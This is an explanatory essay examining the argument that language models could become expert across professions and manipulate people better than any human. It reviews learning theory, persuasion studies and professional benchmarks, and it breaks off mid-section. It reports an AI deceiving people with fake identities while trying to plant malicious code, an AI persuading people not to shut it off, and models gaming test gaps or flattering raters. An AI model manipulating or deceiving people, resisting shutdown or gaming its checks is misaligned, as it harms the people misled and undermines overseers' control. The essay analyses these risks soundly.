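# Could AI reach expert level across many professions, and what would that mean for the manipulation of people?

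## The argument and its basic terms

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, argue, plan and use software tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Developers train these models on very large collections of human writing, including psychology textbooks, sales manuals, court judgments, campaign speeches, novels and much else from the web. Some AI researchers argue that a system with this training could become a skilled psychologist, scientist and politician at once, and could then manipulate people for its own ends or for those of whoever controlled it.

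In this debate, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes much the same distinction.

Proponents tend to make the case in interviews, a sentence or two at a time. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

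1. A model that learns to predict the writing of every profession acquires the skills behind that writing.
2. With enough capability, one system reaches expert level in many professions at once.
3. Its expertise includes the skills by which people understand and influence others.
4. Someone will use those skills against people's interests, or the system will do so itself.

Therefore people face manipulation by something better at it than any human.

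"Expert level" here means performance that matches experienced members of a profession, and a system may match them on exams long before it matches them at whole jobs or at making new discoveries. Even on the most generous reading, premise 2 establishes only that AI would match human experts, while the conclusion is about something better than any human. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests what might make up the difference: greater knowledge, better reasoning, stronger psychological skills, and a willingness to ignore the ethical limits that hold most human persuaders back. Of these, only greater knowledge follows directly from having read everything. The same paper draws an analogy with the board game Go, where AI systems won with strategies that the best players had never imagined, and supposes that a superintelligent system might find equally unfamiliar ways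 of manipulating people. The analogy is loose because a Go program can play itself millions of times and learn for certain who won each game, whereas nobody has an easy and reliable way to measure whether a person has changed their mind.

### From Bostrom to Hinton

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what might follow if machines came to far exceed human intelligence. One chapter covers the "superpowers" that would matter most to a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom used "social manipulation" to mean the ability to model people's psychology, together with rhetoric and persuasion. He thought a machine might use it to recruit human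 supporters, talk its keepers into connecting it to the internet, or win over states and organisations. He judged a machine's skill by how far it exceeds that of the people the machine is dealing with.

Bostrom's machine starts out good at improving its own programming and then builds whatever other skills it lacks, including empathy and political acumen, rather than picking them up from reading. This version of the argument can do without premise 1, but it assumes a machine that redesigns itself. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading group quotes, also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had likened the gap between a supercomputer and a man to the gap between a man and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. His doubt also applies to persuasion, because if the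 main limit is the listener's stubbornness, a far cleverer persuader may do only a little better than a clever one.

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, supplied the first premise, that AI could learn to manipulate people. He announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google, and made this claim at a conference days later. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him as saying that AI could learn this "by reading all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever wrote". He added that a system that could not pull levers itself could get people to pull them. In October of that year, an interviewer asked him why people could not switch off a malevolent machine, and Hinton replied that it would be able to persuade them not to. CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced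 AI* (2023) quotes him naming novels and Machiavelli again, along with "all the political connivances".

Both statements locate the skill in particular books. Hinton has since made a broader claim. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* reported an interview clip in which he said that models had learned to manipulate simply by predicting the next word in documents on the web, because people manipulate each other a lot and the models learned by example. On this account, a model can learn manipulation from ordinary emails and fundraising letters, without reading Machiavelli. This makes the problem harder for developers, who could leave *The Prince* out of the training text but could hardly remove every example of people manipulating each other.

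### How a language model learns

Whether Hinton's broader claim is plausible depends on what the training does. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations arranged in layers and linked by connections of adjustable strength. It takes in text as a string of short pieces (words or parts of words) and calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. To write, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation. Nobody gives it a dictionary or a grammar. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), most people in AI in 1983 expected that humans would have to build the link between words and meanings into a machine by hand. Today's models instead develop their own way of representing meaning during training. Hinton told CBS News in 2023 that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion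 in a human brain, yet knew far more than any person. He took this to suggest that the machines have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of learning. The computer hides the next word in a passage that a person wrote, and the model assigns probabilities to what it might be. The computer then reveals the word and adjusts the model's connections to make that word slightly more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the text reads "fish and" and the model gave "chips" a probability of 0.95, the error is about 0.05 and the connections hardly change. If the model gave the correct word a probability of only 0.01, the error is about 4.6 and the adjustment is much larger. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton used the same phrase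 to explain human learning, saying that a listener learns a lot from a surprising word and very little from "chips". Over trillions of words, the model learns the easy predictions and is left with harder ones, such as the next step in a proof or a skilled negotiator's reply to an insulting offer.

Hinton's case for premise 1 rests on that harder material. He told CBS News that a system has to understand the sentences to predict the next word really accurately. To demonstrate, he gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a riddle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that the interview had ignored both mimicry and unreliability,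 and asked how a system with such a loose grip on reality could count as very intelligent. One riddle cannot settle whether GPT-4 understands, since a good mimic would sometimes give the right answer too. The distinction between understanding and mimicry may matter less for persuasion than for medicine or engineering, because a convincing imitation of a sympathetic friend may move people as well as a real one.

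A model that has only been pre-trained does little but continue documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, adjust it according to ratings by people or other AI systems, and reward it for succeeding at tasks such as fixing a program. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that models take on a wide range of humanlike "personas" from the writing in pre-training, and that researchers believe post-training mostly selects among them. If so, a model learns the persona of a con man as well as that of a family doctor, and post-training decides which of them users usually meet. For this reason researchers distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone tells it to, from its propensity, meaning what it tends to do unasked. Premises 1 to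 3 concern capability, while premise 4 also concerns propensity and people's intentions.

### One system, many professions

The same essay by Amodei contains the fullest description of a system that would satisfy premise 2. He calls it "powerful AI" and repeats a definition from an earlier essay. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything that a person can do through a computer, including directing people and running experiments, and does it more skillfully than the most capable humans. It works alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together. Each copy takes in information and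 acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

That list of fields leaves out psychology and politics. They enter indirectly, through the requirement that the system outdo the best humans at communicating and directing people, and through a later thought experiment in which Amodei imagines 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. So he assumes premise 3 more than he argues for it. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away or considerably further off. His main reason was a trend that he and his colleagues helped to document, in which models improve predictably at nearly every measured cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He conceded that the trend might not continue. It also covers only measured skills, and influence over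 people is harder to measure than programming.

Hinton, according to Brown, has a different reason for expecting such breadth. Many copies of a model can run on different machines and share whatever any one of them learns, while a person must explain quantum mechanics slowly to one person at a time. He compared the result to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices patterns that a doctor who has seen a thousand would miss. By analogy, a system that has held 100 million conversations might notice what changes people's minds, but it would need to find out afterwards whose minds had changed, and an ordinary chat seldom reveals that.

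### Persuasion before general intelligence

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post of 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and that this could lead to "very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. If he is right, the argument doesn't need premise 2, because a system could be good at persuading people while still being poor at chemistry and mediocre at law.

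Altman's post gave no reasons, but Barnes had given some in an earlier essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in the era of OpenAI's GPT-3. She argued that persuasion suits the way these systems learn because conversations last minutes, skilled humans provide plenty of examples to imitate, and feedback comes quickly. She calculated that 100 million dollars would pay people 20 dollars an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI, each ending in a report of their opinions. Planning over months or years doesn't offer so much practice. Barnes also set a demanding test for "highly competent persuasion". Someone who has been told that the AI may lie and fake its evidence talks to it for as long as they like, and must have a 50% chance of then trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. She gave two estimates, which she called "very made-up". The first was a 15% probability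 that such persuasion would be feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The second was 30% for a milder kind, in which a companion or assistant shapes its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would.

Barnes had serious reasons for doubt. People evolved among others who were trying to manipulate them, so easy tricks should be rare. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of control and had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017, which would be surprising if brief messages could easily change people's political views. But Barnes thought that human persuaders are mostly limited by how little time they have with each person, and that an AI companion would not have this limit.

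Another essay, *levels of superpersuasion*, argues that a model gets expert-level training on everything, while most people spend no more than about 1% of their time becoming persuasive. But it also argues that much human persuasion is a trade in which the persuader offers money, status or enjoyable company, and intelligence alone supplies none of these. This is a good objection to the word "any" in the conclusion, because an AI might out-argue every politician and still lack a politician's power to hand out jobs. The objection is weaker where the AI acts for a government or a company that has such things to give.

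### Who would do the manipulating

Premise 4 covers several dangers. The most obvious is that people could deliberately use AI to manipulate others, which they already have incentives to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts yearly spending on digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars and on propaganda at perhaps ten billion. The propaganda figure is uncertain; Barnes guessed tens of billions and said she had seen no reliable estimate.

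A system might also deceive people in pursuit of a goal without being told to. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Anthropic's most advanced model using fake identities, unprompted, to deceive real people while it tried to plant malicious code. The incident shows a propensity to deceive in one setting, but it isn't evidence of superhuman skill, since human fraudsters also use fake identities.

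Altman has come to worry that AI could persuade people without any human or machine intending it. In October 2025 he described a world where everyone talks to the same model, which keeps learning from them and "subtly convinces you of something". His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in his experience as a professor people are pretty hard to persuade, according to the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Barnes had already described one way this could happen. Developers who train systems on customers' approval will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear, and these will then reinforce users' existing mistaken beliefs.

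*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that people will adapt by growing more suspicious of arguments in general once AI can argue well for any view. That would make manipulation less effective, but it would also make people slower to accept true and important claims.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Hinton has cited studies in which AI was as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better when both could see the target's Facebook page. Most persuasion experiments share a simple design. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, for instance that their city should ban cars from the centre, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some (the treated group) then discuss the statement with an AI that argues for it. The rest (the control group) chat with an AI about something unrelated, or do nothing. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

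Suppose that the treated group moves from an average of 45 to 57, and the control group from 45 to 47. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two movements:

(57 − 45) − (47 − 45) = 12 − 2 = 10 points.

Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the AI with 12 points. Two of those came from something else, perhaps a second look at the question or that morning's news.

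The subtraction is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with. Randomisation, which assigns people to groups by chance alone, makes this likely even for traits nobody measured, such as open-mindedness. If participants chose their own group, the people most willing to listen to an AI would choose to talk to it, and the effect would look too large.

Preregistration guards against a different problem, the selective reporting of chance results. Researchers file a public plan before they collect data, stating what they expect, how many people they will recruit and how they will analyse the answers. A team that tests twenty useless messages at the customary 5% threshold can expect about one to appear to work by chance. Without a plan, the team could report that one and leave out the rest.

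A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the result. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. If each group has 500 people, and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval around the 10-point effect runs from about 7.5 to 12.5 points. With 50 people in each group, it runs from about 2 to 18.

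The width of the interval matters most when the question is whether AI is more persuasive than people. The experiment then needs a third group, who talk to a human persuader. If the human achieves 7 points, the AI leads by 3. With 500 people in each group, the interval for that lead runs from about 0.5 to 5.5, so the AI wins narrowly. With 50, the interval extends well below zero, and the results don't establish which was better.

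An average also hides how the change was distributed. An average shift of ten points could mean that everybody shifted by ten, or that one person in five shifted by fifty and the others didn't move. That difference matters to a campaign that needs only a few converts. Barnes also pointed out that what people say straight after a conversation is not always what they believe, and that the shift may not last. A survey some weeks later can show whether it has faded. To find out whether the shift affects what people do, researchers have to observe a choice that requires giving something up, such as a donation.

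## Whether learning from human writing can produce more skill than the writers had

An obvious objection to premise 1 is that a model can't become better than the people it imitates. If it learns to write what doctors write, it should end up about as good as doctors and make the same mistakes. Whether this is right depends on what a model must be able to do to predict text, and on what developers do with the model once it can.

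### What prediction requires

The loss is the sum of a model's word-by-word errors over a text (P stands for probability):

loss = −Σ log P(next word | all the words before it)

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, divide the expected loss into two parts. Some of it is the entropy of language, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because a writer could have continued in several ways. The rest, the excess entropy, comes from what the model has failed to learn. They use a formula that other researchers fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla:

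loss per word = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable connections and D is the number of words in the training text. The entropy is 1.61, and no amount of training can bring the loss below it. With 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion words, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86. Ten times as many of each lowers the loss to about 1.73, which halves the excess over the entropy, from 0.25 to 0.12.

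Much of the excess error comes from misunderstandings. Arora and Goyal borrow an old example in which city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Grammatically, "they" could be either group, but every reader knows it means the councilmen. A model that gives the two readings equal odds has an error of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), where a human has none. To remove that error, the model has to learn something about how councils and crowds behave.

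Knowing what an author believes and wants also helps predict what they will write. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 short articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, he could read the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The network was not explicitly trained to track beliefs, but doing so made the next statement easier to predict.

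Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes how Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating. The researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit high or low. Andreas doesn't claim that such models are reliable. His paper opens with text from one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, although she had always made it for them.

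The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Scientists writing the results section of a paper only need to report what happened, while a model predicting that section has to work out what they found. Predicting which mistake someone will make also requires knowing more than that person does. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has become more skilled than the people who wrote the text.

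Several people who commented on the post accepted that conclusion but doubted that it mattered much. One objected that knowing what the loss would reward does very little to help predict what a real network, with limited size and training text, will achieve. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't factor large numbers this way. He replied to critics that he was only rebutting the claim that training on human text must limit a model to human ability, and the argument works for that purpose.

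Another comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raises a bigger problem for the argument about manipulation. A system that only predicts will continue a text as its writer would have. If no human ever wrote a superhumanly manipulative speech, producing one would be a prediction error. So a model could understand the writers it learned from better than they understood themselves and still write no better than they did, until someone changes how it is used or trained.

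### Averaging away mistakes

The simplest change is to the way the model picks its words. Its probabilities reflect the whole crowd of people who wrote the training text, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest option. To apply a temperature T, the computer raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new probability of answer i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

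At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At lower temperatures the likely answers gain at the expense of the rest.

Suppose that a large number of financial advisers answer questions with seven possible answers. Each adviser is right 40% of the time, and their errors spread evenly over the six wrong answers, 10% to each. A model that has learned this mixture perfectly is also right 40% of the time when it samples normally. At a temperature of 0.5, its chance of being right is

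0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 73%.

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the most likely answer, which is right every time. This is in effect a vote among advisers, none of whom was right more than 40% of the time.

The vote fails when too many advisers make the same mistake. If 50% of them share one error, 40% are right, and the rest give various other wrong answers, the most common answer is wrong. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 then reduces the model's accuracy from 40% to 39%, and at a temperature near zero the model is always wrong.

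Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw only the written moves and the results, not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The team then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a 1500 player should score more than nine points in ten games against a 1000 player.

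The low temperature was essential. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that samples normally can't beat the best of its sources, because its expected score is the average of theirs. On average, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was more than five. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder in different ways, so the low temperature, which acts like a majority vote among them, removes the blunders.

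The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get beyond 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lower variety of moves in its training games explains this. A 1000 player may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way, presumably because people at that level fail to understand the same things. The result shows only that errors can cancel out, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

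They also prove a theorem that bears on premise 2. If experts are perfect in their own field and guess at random everywhere else, a model trained on all of them will, at a low enough temperature, outperform each of them on any test that covers more than one field. But people seldom guess at random outside their field. Lawyers who are wrong about medicine tend to make the same mistakes as everybody else, and voting doesn't correct mistakes that most voters share.

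### Combining skills

A model might also exceed its sources by combining skills that no single writer had all of. Arora and Goyal assume that every passage of text draws on a few basic skills chosen at random, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Ten thousand skills make more than 400 trillion different sets of four, far more than there are passages in any training text. A model that can handle even a tenth of those sets must therefore have learned to combine skills it never saw together. They calculate that, as models grow, competence at such combinations should improve almost as fast as competence at the separate skills.

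The calculation relies on strong assumptions, including that the loss formula is correct and that multiple-choice questions about a passage capture what the model has misunderstood. Skills also come in clusters in real writing, and people who write about tax seldom write about grief. But if the theory is roughly right, a model could explain inheritance tax gently to a new widow, even if few accountants have written such an explanation. It would then be more useful than most accountants in that conversation, without knowing more about tax than the best of them.

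### Learning from results

Neither voting nor combining skills lets a model discover that all its sources were wrong. Reinforcement learning can, provided there is a way to check success, even if no human knows the solution in advance. Developers have the model attempt a problem many times and check each attempt automatically. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failed ones less so. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 2% of the time, a thousand attempts will contain about twenty successes to learn from. If training on those raises its success rate to 5%, the next thousand will contain about fifty.

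Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement from games against itself, far surpassed the best chess programs of its time. Their own models were not trained this way. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that the question of how far pure text prediction could go was academic by 2024, because developers had added so many other kinds of training.

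Reinforcement learning also answers an objection, which one commenter attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that each word a model writes takes it a little further from the human text it learned from. If the model mistakenly writes in a chess analysis that the queen has been captured, it will continue as though this were true, and the rest of the analysis will be wrong. But reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including those with such mistakes. Attempts in which it corrects its mistakes succeed more often, so training makes it more likely to correct them.

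Reinforcement learning depends on how accurately the check identifies success. A program that passes only because its tests have a gap earns the same reward as one that works. The model also has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. Where no automatic check exists, developers fall back on ratings by people, who can reward only what they recognise as good. A model trained that way may become better at impressing its raters than at the task.

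### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Experts never write down much of what they know. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human expertise and finds that experts rely on detailed mental models to know what to notice and what to expect. An expert often sees at once what to do, while a novice has to reason through the options. Sotala retells the psychologist Gary Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed, and at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

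If the lieutenant had written a report that evening, a model could have learned little from it about how to save a crew. But he later told an interviewer that the fire hadn't reacted to the water, and that the room was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. So researchers can get some tacit knowledge into writing by asking the right questions. A model might pick up more by comparing thousands of reports, even if none of the writers could explain their decisions, but only if the reports mention the heat and the quiet.

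This objection is weaker for written persuasion than for firefighting or surgery. An email exchange contains everything one person did to influence the other, but it usually doesn't show the effect. A reader who is won over may never reply, and one who writes "good point" may only want to end the conversation.

### Professions without feedback

Some professions may have little expertise to pass on. Sotala argues that practice makes people better only if they find out how they did, and that in some fields experienced practitioners are not much better than novices. He reproduces a 1992 list by James Shanteau, in which the professions that perform well include weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants, test pilots and livestock judges. Those that perform badly include clinical psychologists, counselors, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers.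 Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never find out.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who admired expert intuition, wrote a paper together in 2009 on when intuition deserves trust. In Sotala's summary, the field must have stable relationships between the signs an expert can see and what happens next, and the expert must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting meet the first condition fairly well, while long-term political forecasting hardly meets it. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied expert forecasts for fifteen years. The early draft of Sotala's paper quotes their report that his highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained people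 who read newspapers.

This is a problem for the argument, because many of the poor performers on Shanteau's list judge people for a living. Their case notes and assessments make up much of the professional writing about human behaviour, and a model that predicts this writing perfectly will reproduce their poor judgements. Voting will help only if their errors differ, and people who studied the same theories at the same schools are likely to make some of the same errors. However, the list mostly concerns judgement rather than influence, and a counsellor who can't predict which clients will recover may still be very good at comforting them.

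Tetlock's later work suggests that some of these fields have more room for improvement than their experts' record implies. His Good Judgment Project asked volunteers to put probabilities on events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a given date, then scored their forecasts. On the scale he used, a perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50–50 guess scores 0.5. The best volunteers, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, although most had no special knowledge of the subjects. They listed many possible causes, weighed each one and made fine distinctions between probabilities. Sotala thinks an AI could do the same with far more causes at once, investigating several in parallel.

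The project supplied the feedback that political experts usually lack. An AI company could do the same for other fields by recording a system's predictions about patients or job applicants and later checking whether they were right. This is a reason to think AI could eventually outdo human experts at judging people, but the improvement would come from the new records rather than existing human writing.

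### Limits on predicting people

More intelligence and more feedback may still not make people predictable. Tetlock found that even good political forecasts get close to chance when they look three to five years ahead. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson give one reason for such limits. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially, so no amount of intelligence can make up for imperfect measurements. After about ten days, for example, detailed weather simulations do worse than historical averages for the place and season. Heninger and Johnson note that individual neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically. They suggest that if whole brains do too, even a superintelligent system might be unable to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

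They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is. Several people who commented on the post also objected that controlling something requires less foresight than predicting it. Nobody can calculate where a pinball will be in a minute, but a good player can keep it within reach of the flippers. Similarly, a persuader in a conversation can see from each reply how the last message was received, and so needs to predict only a sentence or two ahead. One commenter took some comfort from this, because influence that needs constant correction should fade once the person goes away for a while. But an AI companion that someone talks to every day could keep making those corrections.

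Sotala makes the more general point that humans aren't necessarily near the limits of prediction. Kahneman and Klein describe poker as uncertain but learnable, since good play reliably improves the odds even though nobody knows the next card. Persuasion is probably more like poker than five-year forecasting. A system that persuaded six people in a hundred where a skilled human persuaded four would be a much better persuader, even though it would still fail with almost everyone.

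### Books about influence

Hinton's examples of what a model might learn from, Machiavelli and the novels, are unreliable evidence of what influences people. Books about influence mostly record what their authors believed had worked. A consultant whose candidate won will credit the advertising, whatever role the economy played, while consultants who ran similar advertising and lost write fewer memoirs. Novelists decide whether a seduction succeeds. Training on these books can't separate good advice from bad, because a model lowers its loss by predicting the next words, whether or not the advice works.

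But the written record also contains evidence that contradicts the manuals, including controlled experiments on persuasion, court transcripts that end in a verdict, and online arguments in which someone says they changed their mind. To predict these, a model has to learn something about what actually persuades people. It may then learn both what the manuals claim and what works, just as Andreas's network could write as either kind of encyclopedia author. Whether it answers a user's request for help like a sales guru or like an experimental psychologist will depend on the question and on post-training.

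### Where the premise holds best

Premise 1 is most convincing for mathematics, programming and games like chess, where the writing contains nearly everything the work requires and automatic checks can make the model more skilled than the writers. Accounting and much of medical diagnosis come next, since they have good records and people can eventually compare decisions with outcomes. The premise is weaker for surgery and firefighting, where important knowledge is physical and sensory, and weakest for long-range political judgement, where even experts have little to teach.

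Influence over people has no single place in that order. Short written conversations suit the way language models learn, as Barnes argued. Removing blunders could matter as much here as in chess, because a persuader who never lost patience with a stubborn listener or forgot earlier parts of the conversation would be unusual among humans. But persuasion, unlike Go, has no easy, trustworthy check on success. Developers can train models on measured changes of opinion, but a survey answer is a much noisier signal than whether a program runs or crashes, and a system rewarded for agreement may learn to get people to say they agree without changing their minds.

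Political skill is even harder to learn from text. A campaign gets only one result every few years, and that result has many causes. Skilled politicians also relied on favours, timing and remembering who had let them down, and they wrote little of this down honestly. Learning from text could therefore plausibly produce a very good conversational persuader, but there is much less reason to expect it to produce a master politician.

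## How close current systems are to expert level across professions

Premise 2 is that one system can reach expert level in many professions at once. Whether any system has done so depends on the standard for expert level. The standard could be passing a profession's exams, producing a single piece of work as well as a professional would, doing the whole job, or discovering something nobody in the profession knew.

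In law, passing an exam is a much lower standard than doing the job. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023, but exam questions contain every fact the candidate needs, whereas lawyers have to find the relevant facts in files that also contain a lot of irrelevant material. APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting, includes files like these. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which the system has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder also holds files about another client and privacy laws from outside Europe. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on APEX-Agents, 30%. It might do better on ordinary legal work, because the test's creators deliberately made the tasks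 harder for AI.

A system that scored 100% would still not have done a lawyer's whole job. Clients leave out facts that they find embarrassing or don't realize matter, and a lawyer has to get them to talk. Lawyers also advise on whether to sue at all, negotiate with the other side and answer for their mistakes. A discovery in law might be a new argument that courts come to accept. Most good lawyers never make such a discovery, so premise 2 doesn't require one.

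Lawyers must also know when to say that they don't know. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) asks AI models hard factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining when they don't have the right one. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still higher than most clients would accept from a lawyer.

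### Single pieces of work

The broadest comparison of AI with professionals is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. Within each sector, it includes the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay. There are 44 in all, including compliance officers, film editors, estate agents and social workers. People with an average of 14 years in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and loudspeaker goes. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

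For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. They chose the one they preferred or called a tie, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. It was especially good at layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

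The grading was less blind than Patwardhan and colleagues wanted, because a model's writing style could reveal which model it was. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence, though an average over hundreds is more reliable.

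Scores have since risen quickly. Brand and Burnham give a top score of 74% in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages make the lead over humans look larger than it is, because they count ties as successes. One version of GPT-5.2 scored 71%, made up of 50% wins and 21% ties. Two equally good professionals who tied 21% of the time would each win or tie

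21% + (79% / 2) = 60.5%.

So GPT-5.2 was about ten points above equality rather than 21. GPT-5.5 must be well above equality, unless nearly all its successes were ties. However, OpenAI tested its own product and chose which scores to publish.

No newer official comparison with professionals seems to exist. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported results from an adaptation of GDPval by Artificial Analysis, which ranks models against each other. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

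1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which includes models from November 2026, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points. That is 266 more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons between the two. Meta's and Kimi's best models are within ten points of Opus 5.5, which is less than the margin of error. No human expert has a rating on this scale, so these scores can't be converted into a percentage of professionals beaten.

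### Complete freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, got very different results with work that clients had paid for. They bought past projects from freelancers, mostly through the website Upwork, and kept 240 of them. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9. One project, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of their features, took 60 hours. An AI agent (a model that can use software and work through many steps alone) received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as being at least as good as the freelancer's.

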